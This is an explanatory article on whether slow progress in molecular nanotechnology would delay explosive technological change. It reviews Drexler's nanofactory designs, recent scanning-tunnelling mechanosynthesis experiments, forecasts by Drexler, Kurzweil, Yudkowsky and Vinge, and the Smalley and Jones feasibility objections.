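# Whether slow progress in molecular nanotechnology delays explosive technological change

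## Molecular nanotechnology and the question it raises about timelines

Molecular nanotechnology (MNT) is the proposed ability to build complex products to atomic specification with programmable molecular machines. It does not exist yet, but from the mid-1980s on it featured prominently in forecasts of very rapid technological change, usually alongside artificial intelligence (AI), with intelligent machines inventing things and molecular machines building them. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected full MNT around 2025 and human-level AI around 2029.

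The first of those dates has passed, and the second no longer looks rash. In Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, written twenty years after Kurzweil's book, the physicist Richard Jones acknowledges the huge progress in AI but describes MNT as "largely unrealised".

Forecasters with much shorter horizons than Kurzweil's have also misjudged AI, mostly by expecting too little. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest run by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt in mid-2021, in which forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction) in a later tournament gave a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal performance that AI systems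 reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Mathematics needs no laboratory, so these results are weak evidence about how quickly AI could solve a hard problem in surface chemistry.

AI is roughly on Kurzweil's schedule, while MNT has missed its date and has only taken its first steps in the laboratory. Whether the lack of MNT would delay the consequences of advanced AI is disputed, and the answer depends on what MNT would add.

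### What MNT would be

The word "nanotechnology" usually refers to things other than MNT. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation that looked into the field in the 2010s, points out that the term covers carbon nanotubes, DNA origami (strands of DNA that fold themselves into designed shapes) and certain microscopes. None of these lets anyone manufacture large objects under the control of a program, as MNT would.

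Funding also went to the broad field. The 2015 US federal budget provided more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, but Open Philanthropy found no focused research effort aimed at MNT's main goal. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a non-profit that did have that goal, took in $2,194 in 2013. Nanotechnology in the broad sense can therefore make plenty of progress while MNT makes almost none.

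The term "atomically precise manufacturing" is also common and means nearly the same thing. Open Philanthropy associates MNT with the tiny mobile machines in the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, and the newer term with the factory-like systems in his later, more technical *Nanosystems*. Jones uses the terms interchangeably, and the difference matters little for a question about timelines.

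MNT differs from ordinary chemistry in how the reacting molecules meet. A chemist puts huge numbers of molecules in a flask and lets them collide at random. A skilled chemist can use temperature, catalysts and the shapes of the molecules to influence which bonds form, but cannot direct a particular carbon atom to a particular place. This method can make a drug, but it cannot build a machine whose design calls for something different at each of a million sites.

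Mechanosynthesis, the proposed remedy, makes chemical bonds at chosen sites by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, define it as synthesis in which the experimenter positions and orients the reactants in three dimensions, so that bonds form without help from heat, light or electronic excitation. Pushing the reactants together lowers the energy barrier that heat would help them overcome in a flask. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, calculated that the barrier to moving a hydrogen atom from silicon to carbon vanishes once the two sides are close enough, so the reaction will go ahead even at temperatures near absolute zero.

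An assembler is a proposed molecular machine that would do this routinely, guiding chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. A single assembler would be too slow to make anything large enough to pick up. Open Philanthropy quotes performance figures from *Nanosystems* that include more than a million operations per second for each device and a one-kilogram object made in under 10,000 seconds (a little less than three hours). A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so one device placing one atom per operation, a million times a second, would need about 1.6 trillion years. Finishing in 10,000 seconds would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working at once.

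The proposed solution is therefore the nanofactory, a system of many molecular machines working in parallel to make large products, including more nanofactories. The ability to make more nanofactories matters most for forecasts. Starting from one machine, about 52 doublings produce the 5 × 10¹⁵ machines that the kilogram requires. Drexler calculates that such production systems could double their own capital stock in, again, under 10,000 seconds. If that rate held from the first machine, the 52 doublings would take about six days. These are design calculations for equipment that no one knows how to build, and the early doublings would surely be slower. Still, anyone who found the calculations credible had good reason to expect the world to change rather suddenly.

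### Moving atoms today

The nearest existing thing to an assembler's arm is the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), an instrument that images and moves single atoms with a probe held less than about a nanometre from a surface. A voltage drives electrons across the gap by a quantum effect called tunnelling. The current changes steeply with distance, so a controller that raises and lowers the probe to keep the current steady traces the bumps of individual atoms. To move an atom, the operator lowers the probe until it attracts the atom, drags the atom sideways and then raises the probe.

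Barrera and colleagues date atomic positioning of this kind to an experiment with xenon atoms on nickel, and IBM researchers used single atoms to spell out their company's name. But xenon barely sticks to nickel, and moving it makes and breaks no strong chemical bonds. Later researchers worked with strong bonds. They used electrons from the probe to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface, then let in a gas that reacted only at the bare spots. They built transistors around single atoms this way. However, the gas molecules land at random angles, and the method has achieved atomic precision with only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic.

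The main obstacle to true mechanosynthesis was the probe. Experimenters seldom knew how the atoms at its tip were arranged, so they couldn't reliably predict how it would react. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has now overcome this problem on silicon. Barrera and colleagues removed single hydrogen atoms in 27 of 28 trials, and Cowie and colleagues then placed pairs of carbon atoms in 184 of 197. This is mechanosynthesis, but the instrument is not yet an assembler, because it is an ordinary large machine that positions material at one site at a time.

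Some molecular machinery works, because living cells run on it. The ribosomes in every cell read strands of RNA and join amino acids in the order each strand specifies. The resulting proteins do most of the cell's work, including building more ribosomes, and a bacterium in good conditions can copy itself in under an hour. Drexler cited cells as proof that a sophisticated nanotechnology is possible, and Jones, who doubts much else in Drexler's programme, finds that argument convincing.

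Biology shows that molecules can manufacture other molecules from coded instructions, but it has no example of the dry, stiff products that MNT's proponents most want, such as a diamond gearbox. Cells operate in warm water, where random thermal motion jostles every part and many structures fold or assemble themselves. Proponents call the materials for their products "diamondoid", meaning any rigid, strongly bonded solid like diamond (chemists reserve the word for small cage-shaped hydrocarbons such as adamantane).

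### What "explosive" means

People in this debate use several terms for very fast change, often interchangeably. The loosest is the Singularity, which Kurzweil describes as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In his account, growth rates stay finite but become high enough that the change looks like a sudden break to anyone living through it.

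An intelligence explosion is a narrower kind of change, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. Kurzweil quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's classic 1965 statement of the idea. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a still better machine, which could do the same again. The expected result is superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

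All of that could in principle happen inside data centres, while the rest of the economy went on much as before. An industrial explosion is a rapid rise in physical production caused by automated factories and robots building more of themselves. It could not be confined to data centres, because it needs mines, power stations and the movement of large amounts of material. Explosive growth is a statistical term for world output growing many times faster than today, with 30% a year as a common threshold.

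Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. A quantity growing at a rate *g* per year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. That is about 23 years at 3% a year, roughly the recent pace of the world economy, and about 2.6 years at 30%. Over two decades, an economy grows to 1.8 times its original size at the first rate and 190 times at the second.

The doubling time of world output has dropped sharply once before. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past seven millennia, then sped up within a few centuries towards a doubling time of about 15 years. That sixtyfold acceleration came from steam, steel and electricity. Going from 15 years to 2.6 would be less than a sixfold acceleration. The comparison doesn't show whether another acceleration is coming, but it weakens the assumption that only a radically new way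 of handling atoms could produce one.

### Two claims, and what follows from them

The belief that slow progress in MNT delays explosive technological change assumes that such change cannot happen until MNT exists, which can be called the dependence claim. Soft Machines attributes a similar claim to Kurzweil's forecast. In Jones's reading of that forecast, superintelligence acts on the physical world through nanotechnology, and without it a machine, however fast it could think, would still have to wait for somebody to build what it had designed.

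Others reject some version of the claim. *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* suggests that runaway AI may be the first of the big problems to arrive, because "it doesn't require full molecular manufacturing to come online first". This point concerns the intelligence explosion, and someone could accept it while still believing that explosive industrial growth depends on MNT. Davidson and MacAskill go further in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research group Forethought. They divide the industrial explosion into phases. AI first directs human labour, then autonomous machines replicate themselves, and only after that does atomically precise manufacturing appear. In this ordering, MNT is a late product of explosive change and so could hardly be a precondition for it.

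The other claim, the speed-up claim, is that advanced AI would develop MNT within a few years or less, however slow human progress has been. Jones reports that this is the prevailing view in Silicon Valley, but doubts it. The claim assumes that MNT is physically possible, since even advanced AI could not build a machine that the laws of nature rule out.

The two claims are independent, so there are four combinations.

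| | Speed-up claim true | Speed-up claim false |
|---|---|---|
| **Dependence claim true** | Explosive change follows advanced AI within a few years | Explosive change waits for MNT, perhaps for decades |
| **Dependence claim false** | Explosive change can begin without MNT, which soon joins it | Explosive change can begin without MNT, which comes late or never |

Slow progress in MNT delays explosive change only in the top right-hand cell. As an illustration with invented dates, suppose that advanced AI arrives in 2030, that explosive change requires MNT, and that laboratory setbacks push the date at which unaided human research would achieve MNT from 2050 to 2080. If advanced AI needs three years to develop MNT, explosive change can begin in 2033 with or without the setbacks. If AI needs sixty years, human research achieves MNT first, and the setbacks delay explosive change by thirty years.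 If MNT is impossible, the dependence claim implies that explosive change never comes.

The table simplifies real positions, because both claims come in degrees. AI might cut the remaining work on MNT from sixty years to twenty, which would be a large speed-up but still a long wait. The strength of the dependence claim varies with how much change counts as explosive. A doubling time of 2.6 years is more than 8,000 times longer than the 10,000 seconds in *Nanosystems*. Someone could consistently think that robots and conventional factories could achieve a doubling time of 2.6 years, but that only nanofactories could come close to 10,000 seconds.

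## 1986 to 2005: forecasts that made nanotechnology a step towards the Singularity

Drexler spent more than a decade on the work that led to the speeds in *Nanosystems*, beginning with proteins. In *Molecular Engineering* (1981), a short paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, he argued that the ability to design proteins would open a path to building devices to complex atomic specifications. He thought this path would bypass the obstacles facing chipmakers, who carve small features out of larger pieces of material.

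The path starts with proteins, which a biologist can get a cell to make by adding the DNA that encodes them. Proteins with matching shapes will stick together on their own as thermal motion knocks them about, so a set of them could form a simple machine that holds reactive groups of atoms in position. That machine would help build a sturdier one from better materials, and after several generations the machinery would rely little on biology.

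In 1981 nobody could reliably predict how a protein would fold. Drexler thought engineers could manage without a general solution because they could search an enormous number of sequences for one that folds predictably, whereas someone studying a natural protein has to work with the sequence evolution produced. In a 1988 note, he reported substantial progress in designing protein structures compared with predicting them.

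### The replicator in *Engines of Creation*

*Engines of Creation* (1986) presented these ideas to a general audience and made self-copying central to them. The nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle quote its best-known calculation in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). Drexler imagined a replicator, a tiny machine with assembler arms and a simple computer. He estimated that its parts would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin. If it placed a million atoms per second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes.

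One replicator would make 36 copies of itself in ten hours. If every copy also made copies, the population would double 36 times in that period, reaching about 68.7 billion (2³⁶). COMPUTE! (1987), a home-computing magazine, repeated this figure and added that the replicators would outweigh the solar system after a couple of days.

The multiplication is correct. If the atoms are mostly carbon, the 68.7 billion replicators weigh about 1.4 milligrams, and another 121 doublings, or about 34 hours, would take them past the mass of the Sun. But Drexler's replicator was floating in a bottle of chemicals. If the bottle held one kilogram of usable material, the replicators would use it up after about 56 doublings, in the sixteenth hour. After that, growth would depend on how quickly someone could supply more material.

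Drexler also devoted a chapter of *Engines* to AI. He expected automated engineering to bring assemblers sooner, and assemblers to build much better computers for AI to run on. In 1986 he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to organise discussion of the changes ahead, which they considered inevitable, according to MIT Technology Review. The institute has since described progress in nanotechnology and in artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) as "mutually accelerating". It expects nanofactories to make computers thousands of times more powerful and thousands of times cheaper.

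So a modest version of the speed-up claim was there from the start. Claiming that software will help an engineer design a molecular gear is much weaker than claiming that a superintelligence will develop the whole technology in a year. And if the two technologies speed each other up but neither depends on the other, a delay in one slows the other without stopping it.

### The factory in *Nanosystems*

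In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler replaced the free-floating replicator with a factory. No single device in the factory can copy itself, but together the devices might be able to make all the parts they contain. In a letter for the 2007 edition of *Engines*, he called self-replicating assemblers unnecessarily complex and inefficient.

Freitas and Merkle describe the design as a system weighing about one kilogram that makes a one-kilogram product, about 20 centimetres across, in roughly an hour. Small organic molecules enter in solution. A sorting mechanism picks out the right ones and turns them to face the right way. Mills, which repeat the same operation like tiny production lines, then build them into blocks up to a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) wide. Programmable arms join these blocks into larger ones, and larger arms join those, until the product is complete.

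Drexler calls this convergent assembly. It solves a problem of scale, because a machine big enough to handle a finished car could never place the car's atoms one at a time. The full system has ten stages, which are enough to get from molecules to a car if every part consists of a thousand smaller parts.

The speed comes from a scaling rule. Suppose a robot arm a metre long makes one movement per second. An arm a millionth as long, with its tip moving at the same speed, can make a million movements per second because each movement covers a millionth of the distance. Each arm handles pieces in proportion to its own size, so a kilogram of small arms processes a million times as much material per second as a kilogram of large ones. Drexler made this point in a 2003 debate that Freitas and Merkle quote, and it was his main reason for expecting molecular manufacturing to be so productive.

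By this rule, today's instruments are far too large to deposit their own mass quickly. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the technology's consequences, described a typical scanning probe microscope as weighing two kilograms and carrying out ten operations per second. If each operation deposits one carbon atom, the microscope needs about 3 × 10¹⁷ years to deposit its own mass. The replicator in *Engines* needs 17 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from size, since the replicator's arm is only 100,000 times faster, while the microscope has about 10¹⁷ times as many atoms to deposit.

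Drexler also needed very low error rates. In a popular account from 1991 that Freitas and Merkle quote, he put the achievable rate at one in a trillion and said that large products would have "just a few atoms out of place". But at that rate, if each operation places one atom, a kilogram of diamond would have about 50 trillion misplaced atoms. A cubic micrometre contains about 176 billion atoms, so about one block of that size in six would have a fault. These faults need not ruin the product, but the factory has to tolerate faults in its own parts, and Drexler included sections on redundancy and system lifetimes.

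Under the claim about self-copying, a one-kilogram system that makes a kilogram of products in an hour can copy itself in that time only if it can make all of its own components. (The limit of 10,000 seconds for doubling capital is longer, at about 2.8 hours.) No existing factory makes all of its own machine tools, motors and computer chips. Conventional industry meets the condition only as a whole, with people doing the work that its machines don't.

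Drexler planned the stages of development by working backwards from the finished factory. The first stage uses molecular building blocks that assemble themselves or that a probe puts together. Next come simple machines that work in liquid, and then stiff diamond-like materials in a sealed, chemically inert environment. The silicon experiments of 2025 and 2026 instead started with a hard surface in a vacuum.

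### What self-copying does to the numbers

Going from a starting mass *m* to a final mass *M* takes log₂(*M*/*m*) doublings. A million tonnes is 10⁹ kilograms, so a one-kilogram system reaches that mass in about 30 doublings and a one-gram system in about 40.

| Doubling time | From one kilogram to a million tonnes | From one gram to a million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 hours | 40 hours |
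| 10,000 seconds | 3.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 day | 30 days | 40 days |
| 1 year | 30 years | 40 years |
| 2.6 years | 78 years | 104 years |

If a system doubles quickly, its starting size hardly matters. Starting a thousand times larger saves about ten doublings, or ten days if each takes a day. This is why proponents of MNT could treat the first working nanofactory as the decisive event. The Foresight Institute, which expects capital to double in days or less, thinks the first nanofactory could quickly lead to one in every home, given the right laws.

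With slow doubling, the same saving amounts to ten years, and the starting stock matters a great deal. Ordinary robots that double once a year would take 30 years to grow from one kilogram to a million tonnes, but less than seven years from 10,000 tonnes, and no one would start with just a kilogram. An industrial explosion without MNT can begin with existing factories, an advantage that the table leaves out.

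Machines that copy themselves quickly also produce goods quickly. A million tonnes of equipment that makes its own mass every hour produces 8.8 billion tonnes a year, more than four times the world's steel production. The same mass of equipment with a one-year cycle produces a million tonnes a year, equal to about five hours of world steel production.

Long before then, something other than the machines' speed would limit growth. Suppose that each kilogram of working equipment gives off one kilowatt of heat, about half as much as an electric kettle. A million tonnes would give off a terawatt, more than a quarter of the world's average electricity use. The equipment would also need almost nine billion tonnes of purified feedstock a year. Nanofactories might build the power plants and refineries too, but those would need land, permits and raw materials. The table shows how long copying would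 take if nothing else slowed it.

### Drexler's dates

None of this establishes when the first nanofactory will exist. At a Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked Drexler what to expect by 2010 if MNT received the kind of support that biotechnology had enjoyed over the previous decade. Drexler replied that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how a research programme would progress. He then gave the answer he commonly gave, that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications, which pointed to about 2007.

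His other dates fall within a decade of that one. Readers disagree about what he predicted in *Engines*. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022) gives his estimate as thirty years, or 2016, and MIT Technology Review gives it as "a few decades". The roboticist Hans Moravec, who reviewed the book favourably, took the estimate to be less than fifty years, which would mean before 2036.

In 1993 Drexler told *Wired* that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", according to Elon University's archive of predictions from that period. Those trends are a weak basis for a forecast about MNT. Chipmakers did keep shrinking their devices, and by 2015 the gates of the newest transistors were about 20 nanometres long, somewhat under a hundred atoms. But they did this by improving ways of etching and depositing material in bulk, which doesn't show when anyone will be able to build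 a machine that places atoms.

The economist Robin Hanson made this point more generally in *My Critique Of Drexler*. He praised Drexler's conclusions about what physics allows, but noted that they are consistent with growth continuing at current rates for a few more centuries before it reaches the limits of nanotechnology, or even with progress slowing tenfold and taking millennia. Hanson guessed that in the 27 years after *Engines* the world had come about 10–30% of the way. At the same average rate, the rest would take until somewhere between 2076 and 2256. These dates are only as reliable as his guess, but they show how much a forecast can change when someone extrapolates from progress on MNT itself.

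### Yudkowsky in 1999

The earliest predicted date came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then about twenty and later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, quotes his essay in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky reported that Drexler was by then giving a rough estimate of 2013, but Yudkowsky's own guess was "no later than 2010".

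He had several reasons. Machines could already produce any DNA sequence, and cells could use it to make protein. Probes could position single atoms and had recently formed chemical bonds. He also recalled a graph of the smallest size of material people could manipulate, which reached single atoms around 2035. He discounted that date because the graph predated the scanning tunnelling microscope and IBM's xenon letters.

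He also argued that very little information was missing. He thought that a 100K file sent back by time machine would be enough to describe a protein capable of building the crucial device, and that nanotechnology would then arrive "overnight". He may be right, but the file's size is almost no guide to how long people would take to find the data. There are about 10^240,000 possible files of that size, and each serious guess has to be tested in a laboratory or a trustworthy simulation.

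The 2035 date that Yudkowsky set aside has held up better than the one he preferred. Getting from the xenon letters to a factory requires strong bonds, known probe tips, three-dimensional structures and self-copying, and his preferred date left eleven years for all of them.

Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnology would come before the Singularity and destroy the world. He did not see it as a step towards the Singularity. In a mailing-list message of January 1999, he called it "a wild card" that might arrive at any time and predicted that its first uses would be entirely destructive. He hoped that superintelligence would arrive first and could then keep nanotechnology under control. On this view, slow progress in molecular nanotechnology leaves more time for the Singularity to happen safely.

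As Garfinkel understands it, the forecast was a substantial part of the case for founding the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which at first set out to build AI quickly because of the danger from nanotechnology. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) proposed a target date of 2010, and preferably 2005, for a self-improving AI. In early 2001, he wrote that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected.

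Garfinkel stresses how young Yudkowsky was and says he deliberately chose examples of poor predictions by Yudkowsky, so the episode is not a fair sample of Yudkowsky's record. Yudkowsky has also disowned what he wrote in those years. The episode is still useful evidence of how MNT looked to a well-read enthusiast in 1999, when a run of impressive microscope results made the remaining work seem short.

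### Kurzweil's schedule

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already shown that a forecast of the Singularity need not include nanotechnology. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) kept to those dates and described the event in a way that does not require an assembler: the creation of beings, or the transformation of people into beings, that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect.

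In his much more elaborate forecast of 2005, Kurzweil extrapolated exponential trends in computing, brain scanning, miniaturisation and other fields. He put the Singularity in 2045, sixteen years after human-level AI and about twenty after full MNT. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarised the case as resting on advances in AI, neuroscience and nanotechnology together. He thought it possible that people would have nanobots and superintelligent AI in a century, but less likely than enthusiasts supposed.

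Some of the scenario plainly needs MNT or something close to it, because it involves rebuilding the material world molecule by molecule, which is close to a definition of MNT. Kurzweil expected nanorobots to travel through the bloodstream and repair the body cell by cell. In a passage that Richard Jones quotes in *Coming soon (or not)*, he pictured them throughout "our bodies, our brains, and our environment", overcoming pollution and poverty and greatly extending life.

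Uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer, is a less clear case. Kurzweil wanted nanorobots to read the state of a living brain from the inside. Researchers can also map a dead brain by cutting it into thin slices and photographing each one with an electron microscope. In 2024 they completed such a map for an adult fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. A wiring map also leaves out much of what the neurons are doing. Uploading might still be possible without nanorobots, though slicing would destroy the original brain.

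Human-level AI doesn't need molecular nanotechnology, but in 2005 many people expected nanotechnology to help develop it. Kurzweil thought it would allow brain scans detailed enough to show programmers how intelligence works. Nanotechnology was also expected to improve computer hardware. *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* estimated that a human-equivalent machine would need between 10 trillion and 10,000 trillion operations per second, with Kurzweil's estimate at the top of that range. It projected that $1,000 would buy one trillion operations per second in 2010, 1,000 trillion in 2020 and a million trillion in 2030, assuming that atomically precise nanotechnology would keep the trend going.

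If that had been right, slow progress in MNT would have held up AI. The hardware did fall behind the projection. A $700 graphics card from 2020 performs about 30 trillion standard arithmetic operations per second, a small fraction of the 1,000 trillion expected for $1,000. AI companies made up the difference by buying huge numbers of chips and using them for the simpler arithmetic that neural networks can tolerate. Their programs learned mostly from text and images, with little help from brain scans. The AI that exists today needed neither of the contributions expected from nanotechnology.

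It is less clear whether the Singularity itself depends on nanotechnology. Kurzweil chose 2045 as the year in which the machine intelligence created would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Enough chips and power stations could in principle achieve that without nanorobots, but the merger of people with their machines, which he cared about most, would have to wait for them. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he kept both 2029 and 2045, and he now expects nanorobots to connect human brains to computers in the 2030s.

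### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | Assemblers in about thirty years, on one reading | Missed |
| Drexler, 1992 | Fifteen years "would not be surprising" for large-scale applications | Missed |
| Drexler, 1993 | Remarkable results from miniaturisation around 2015 | Much smaller chips, no molecular factories |
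| Vinge, 1993 | Singularity between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanotechnology by 2010 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Target of 2010 for self-improving AI | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Full MNT around 2025 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI in 2029 | Not yet due, roughly on schedule |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity in 2045 | Not yet due |

The forecasts for MNT missed by a wide margin. Nobody has made an assembler, let alone a factory that copies itself. In medicine, the nearest success to Kurzweil's nanorobots is the fatty particle that carries messenger RNA into cells in some covid vaccines, which has no motor, arm or computer. Soft Machines gives the particle as an example of nanotechnology that works by analogy with cell biology.

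The failed dates are weaker evidence against MNT than they would be if the forecasts had been independent. Yudkowsky knew Drexler's estimate when he made his own, and Kurzweil adopted Drexler's designs. The misses amount to little more than one shared error about how much work remained. They don't show that the machines are impossible. That question depends on physics and chemistry, and critics were already raising it in the 1990s.

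Drexler's 1992 answer was also to a question about a well-funded programme, and no such programme followed. His 1986 forecast had a long horizon of thirty years. If assemblers appeared by 2046, it would have been wrong by at most a factor of two, which is respectable for a technology that nobody had begun to build. Yudkowsky's forecast of eleven years is already off by more than that, because twenty-seven years have passed.

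Drexler himself stopped sounding as though the technology were near. Contrary, an investment firm, quotes him as saying in 2022 that the field was still building tools to build the tools that would build further tools. He has since become more hopeful, arguing in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that AI has changed the outlook.

Kurzweil expected molecular nanotechnology about four years before human-level AI, so his forecast didn't depend on AI to invent it. Human-level AI will now probably come first, and anyone who still expects nanorobots in the 2030s is relying on AI to do most of the remaining work.

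## 2001 to 2013: the dispute over feasibility and the attempt on diamond

AI can finish the work on MNT only if the machines are physically possible. In September 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that they are not. Smalley had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms, and he was a leading advocate of government research on nanotechnology in the broad sense. He knew Drexler's ideas well, because reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had drawn him into the field.

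### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

When two atoms bond, the atoms around them move as well, because the electrons in neighbouring bonds shift. Smalley thought that a typical reaction involves five to fifteen atoms, and that a machine in complete control of it would need a separate manipulator for each one. The manipulators would also be made of atoms, which limits how thin they can be. The reaction takes place in a region about a nanometre across, the length of six or seven carbon–carbon bonds, so a dozen manipulators will not fit around it. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem.

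His "sticky fingers" problem is the difficulty of releasing an atom after moving it into place. Unlike a bricklayer's hand, a molecular arm usually has to bond chemically with its cargo to hold it, then break that bond without breaking the new one between the cargo and the product. Smalley expected the atom to stay on the arm much of the time. He considered both problems fundamental and concluded that self-copying mechanical nanorobots are impossible.

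Drexler and seven colleagues published a rebuttal the same year. They pointed out that many reactions involve just two reactants, so a surface can hold one and a single arm can hold the other. They accepted that some reactions would suffer from sticky fingers but saw no reason to think that all would. They also argued that ribosomes could not work if either problem were fundamental, since a ribosome holds amino acids in position and still lets go of the finished protein.

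*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters in which the two men argued directly. Drexler complained that Smalley was attacking a machine nobody had proposed. He said assemblers would position reactive molecules, whose atoms need no "fingers" because bonds to neighbouring atoms already hold them in place.

Smalley took this as an admission that fingers could not place single atoms, and he changed his argument. He agreed that an arm with something like an enzyme at its tip could do precise chemistry. But enzymes work in water, he wrote, so they can't build anything unstable in water. Living things make wood and bone, but never silicon crystals or steel. He asked Drexler to describe any enzyme-like chemistry he had that worked without water, saying that chemists had missed it for centuries.

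Drexler replied that his nanofactories contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together, an arrangement he called machine-phase chemistry. A positioning device can keep a molecule away from all but the intended site, which prevents most side reactions. Groups of atoms fixed near the site could do the work of a solvent. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer would change the reactants or their positions, or choose something else to make.

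In his last letter, Smalley granted that a robot arm can make two molecules react, but he expected it to produce the wrong reaction most of the time. For the right reaction, the atoms have to follow a particular path from their starting arrangement to the final one. Fifteen atoms have 45 coordinates, and an arm that moves and turns a rigid object sets only six. He had never seen a convincing argument that there was more than "a very, very short list" of reliable reactions to choose from instead.

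### Which points Drexler answered

Drexler answered the fat-fingers objection. Stiff bonds and the attraction between the reactants settle most of the coordinates that the arm doesn't set. A chemist with a flask controls none of the 45 coordinates directly and still gets good yields from many reactions. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves atoms and molecules with scanning probes, came to the same conclusion despite serious doubts about MNT. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes him as saying that Smalley raised other important criticisms but "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis".

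The argument that controlled synthesis needs water is also weak. Manufacturers grow silicon crystals from molten silicon and deposit diamond from hot gas, and some enzymes work in organic solvents. In a June 2004 letter, included in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusion, but none who would endorse the claim about water.

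He only partly answered the sticky-fingers objection. Ribosomes show that a molecular machine can release what it holds, but evolution had a very long time to find molecules that behave this way. Anyone who designs a new tool has to show that it will release its cargo. Moriarty had lost count of the experiments in his own laboratory that failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the probe.

Of Smalley's objections, only the "short list" has lasted. Drexler replied that skilled chemists can already make a vast range of structures in solution or from vapour, and that positional control would add to it. But a chemist can discard the molecules that react wrongly, whereas a nanofactory would build them into the product. Only experiments could show which reactions are reliable enough, and hardly any had been done by 2003. Contrary credits Oyabu and colleagues with the first such experiment,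 which used mechanical force alone to remove an atom from a very cold silicon surface and put one back in the same place.

The exchange also left the machine's design vague. When Smalley asked how it would detect errors and replace damaged parts, Drexler referred him to *Nanosystems*. Steven Edwards observed in *The Nanotech Pioneers* (2006) that *Nanosystems* gives the number of atoms in a manipulator arm, about four million, but doesn't specify which atoms or how anyone would put them together.

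### Jones's objection

Smalley died in October 2005. By then Richard Jones had developed a different criticism. He accepted that mechanosynthesis might be possible but questioned whether machines built that way would work well. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), he wrote that Drexler's approach breaks no physical law but, of all the routes to sophisticated nanoscale machines, is the least likely to deliver results. He argued that designs that work at our scale get worse as they shrink.

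One reason is viscosity. Engineers compare the effects of inertia and viscosity using the Reynolds number, *ρvL*/*η*, where *ρ* is the density of the fluid, *v* the speed, *L* the size of the object and *η* the viscosity. The number is around a billion for a large submarine and about one hundred-thousandth for a machine a micrometre long that travels through water at ten micrometres a second. At such a low Reynolds number, inertia has almost no effect, so a bacterium that stops swimming coasts for less than the width of an atom.

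The second reason is Brownian motion, the jostling of small objects by the molecules around them. It would constantly knock a tiny submarine about and flex its internal parts. The third reason is that small objects have a lot of surface for their volume. Shrinking a part to a thousandth of its length makes this ratio a thousand times larger, so the forces between surfaces start to dominate, and Jones expected the submarine to stick to the first thing it touched.

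Cells rely on the same effects. Brownian motion carries molecules to where the cell needs them, and surface forces hold them together once they arrive. Drexler thought engineers should easily outdo evolution, which had to work with soft materials. Jones thinks that soft materials suit conditions at this scale and that engineers should copy them.

MNT's proponents have a good reply, which is that a nanofactory's machinery would work in a sealed vacuum, with no liquid to resist motion and no molecules to bombard the parts. The parts would be as stiff as diamond, with clean, atomically smooth surfaces. This removes the problem of viscosity inside the factory, but not for a medical nanorobot, which has to work in blood.

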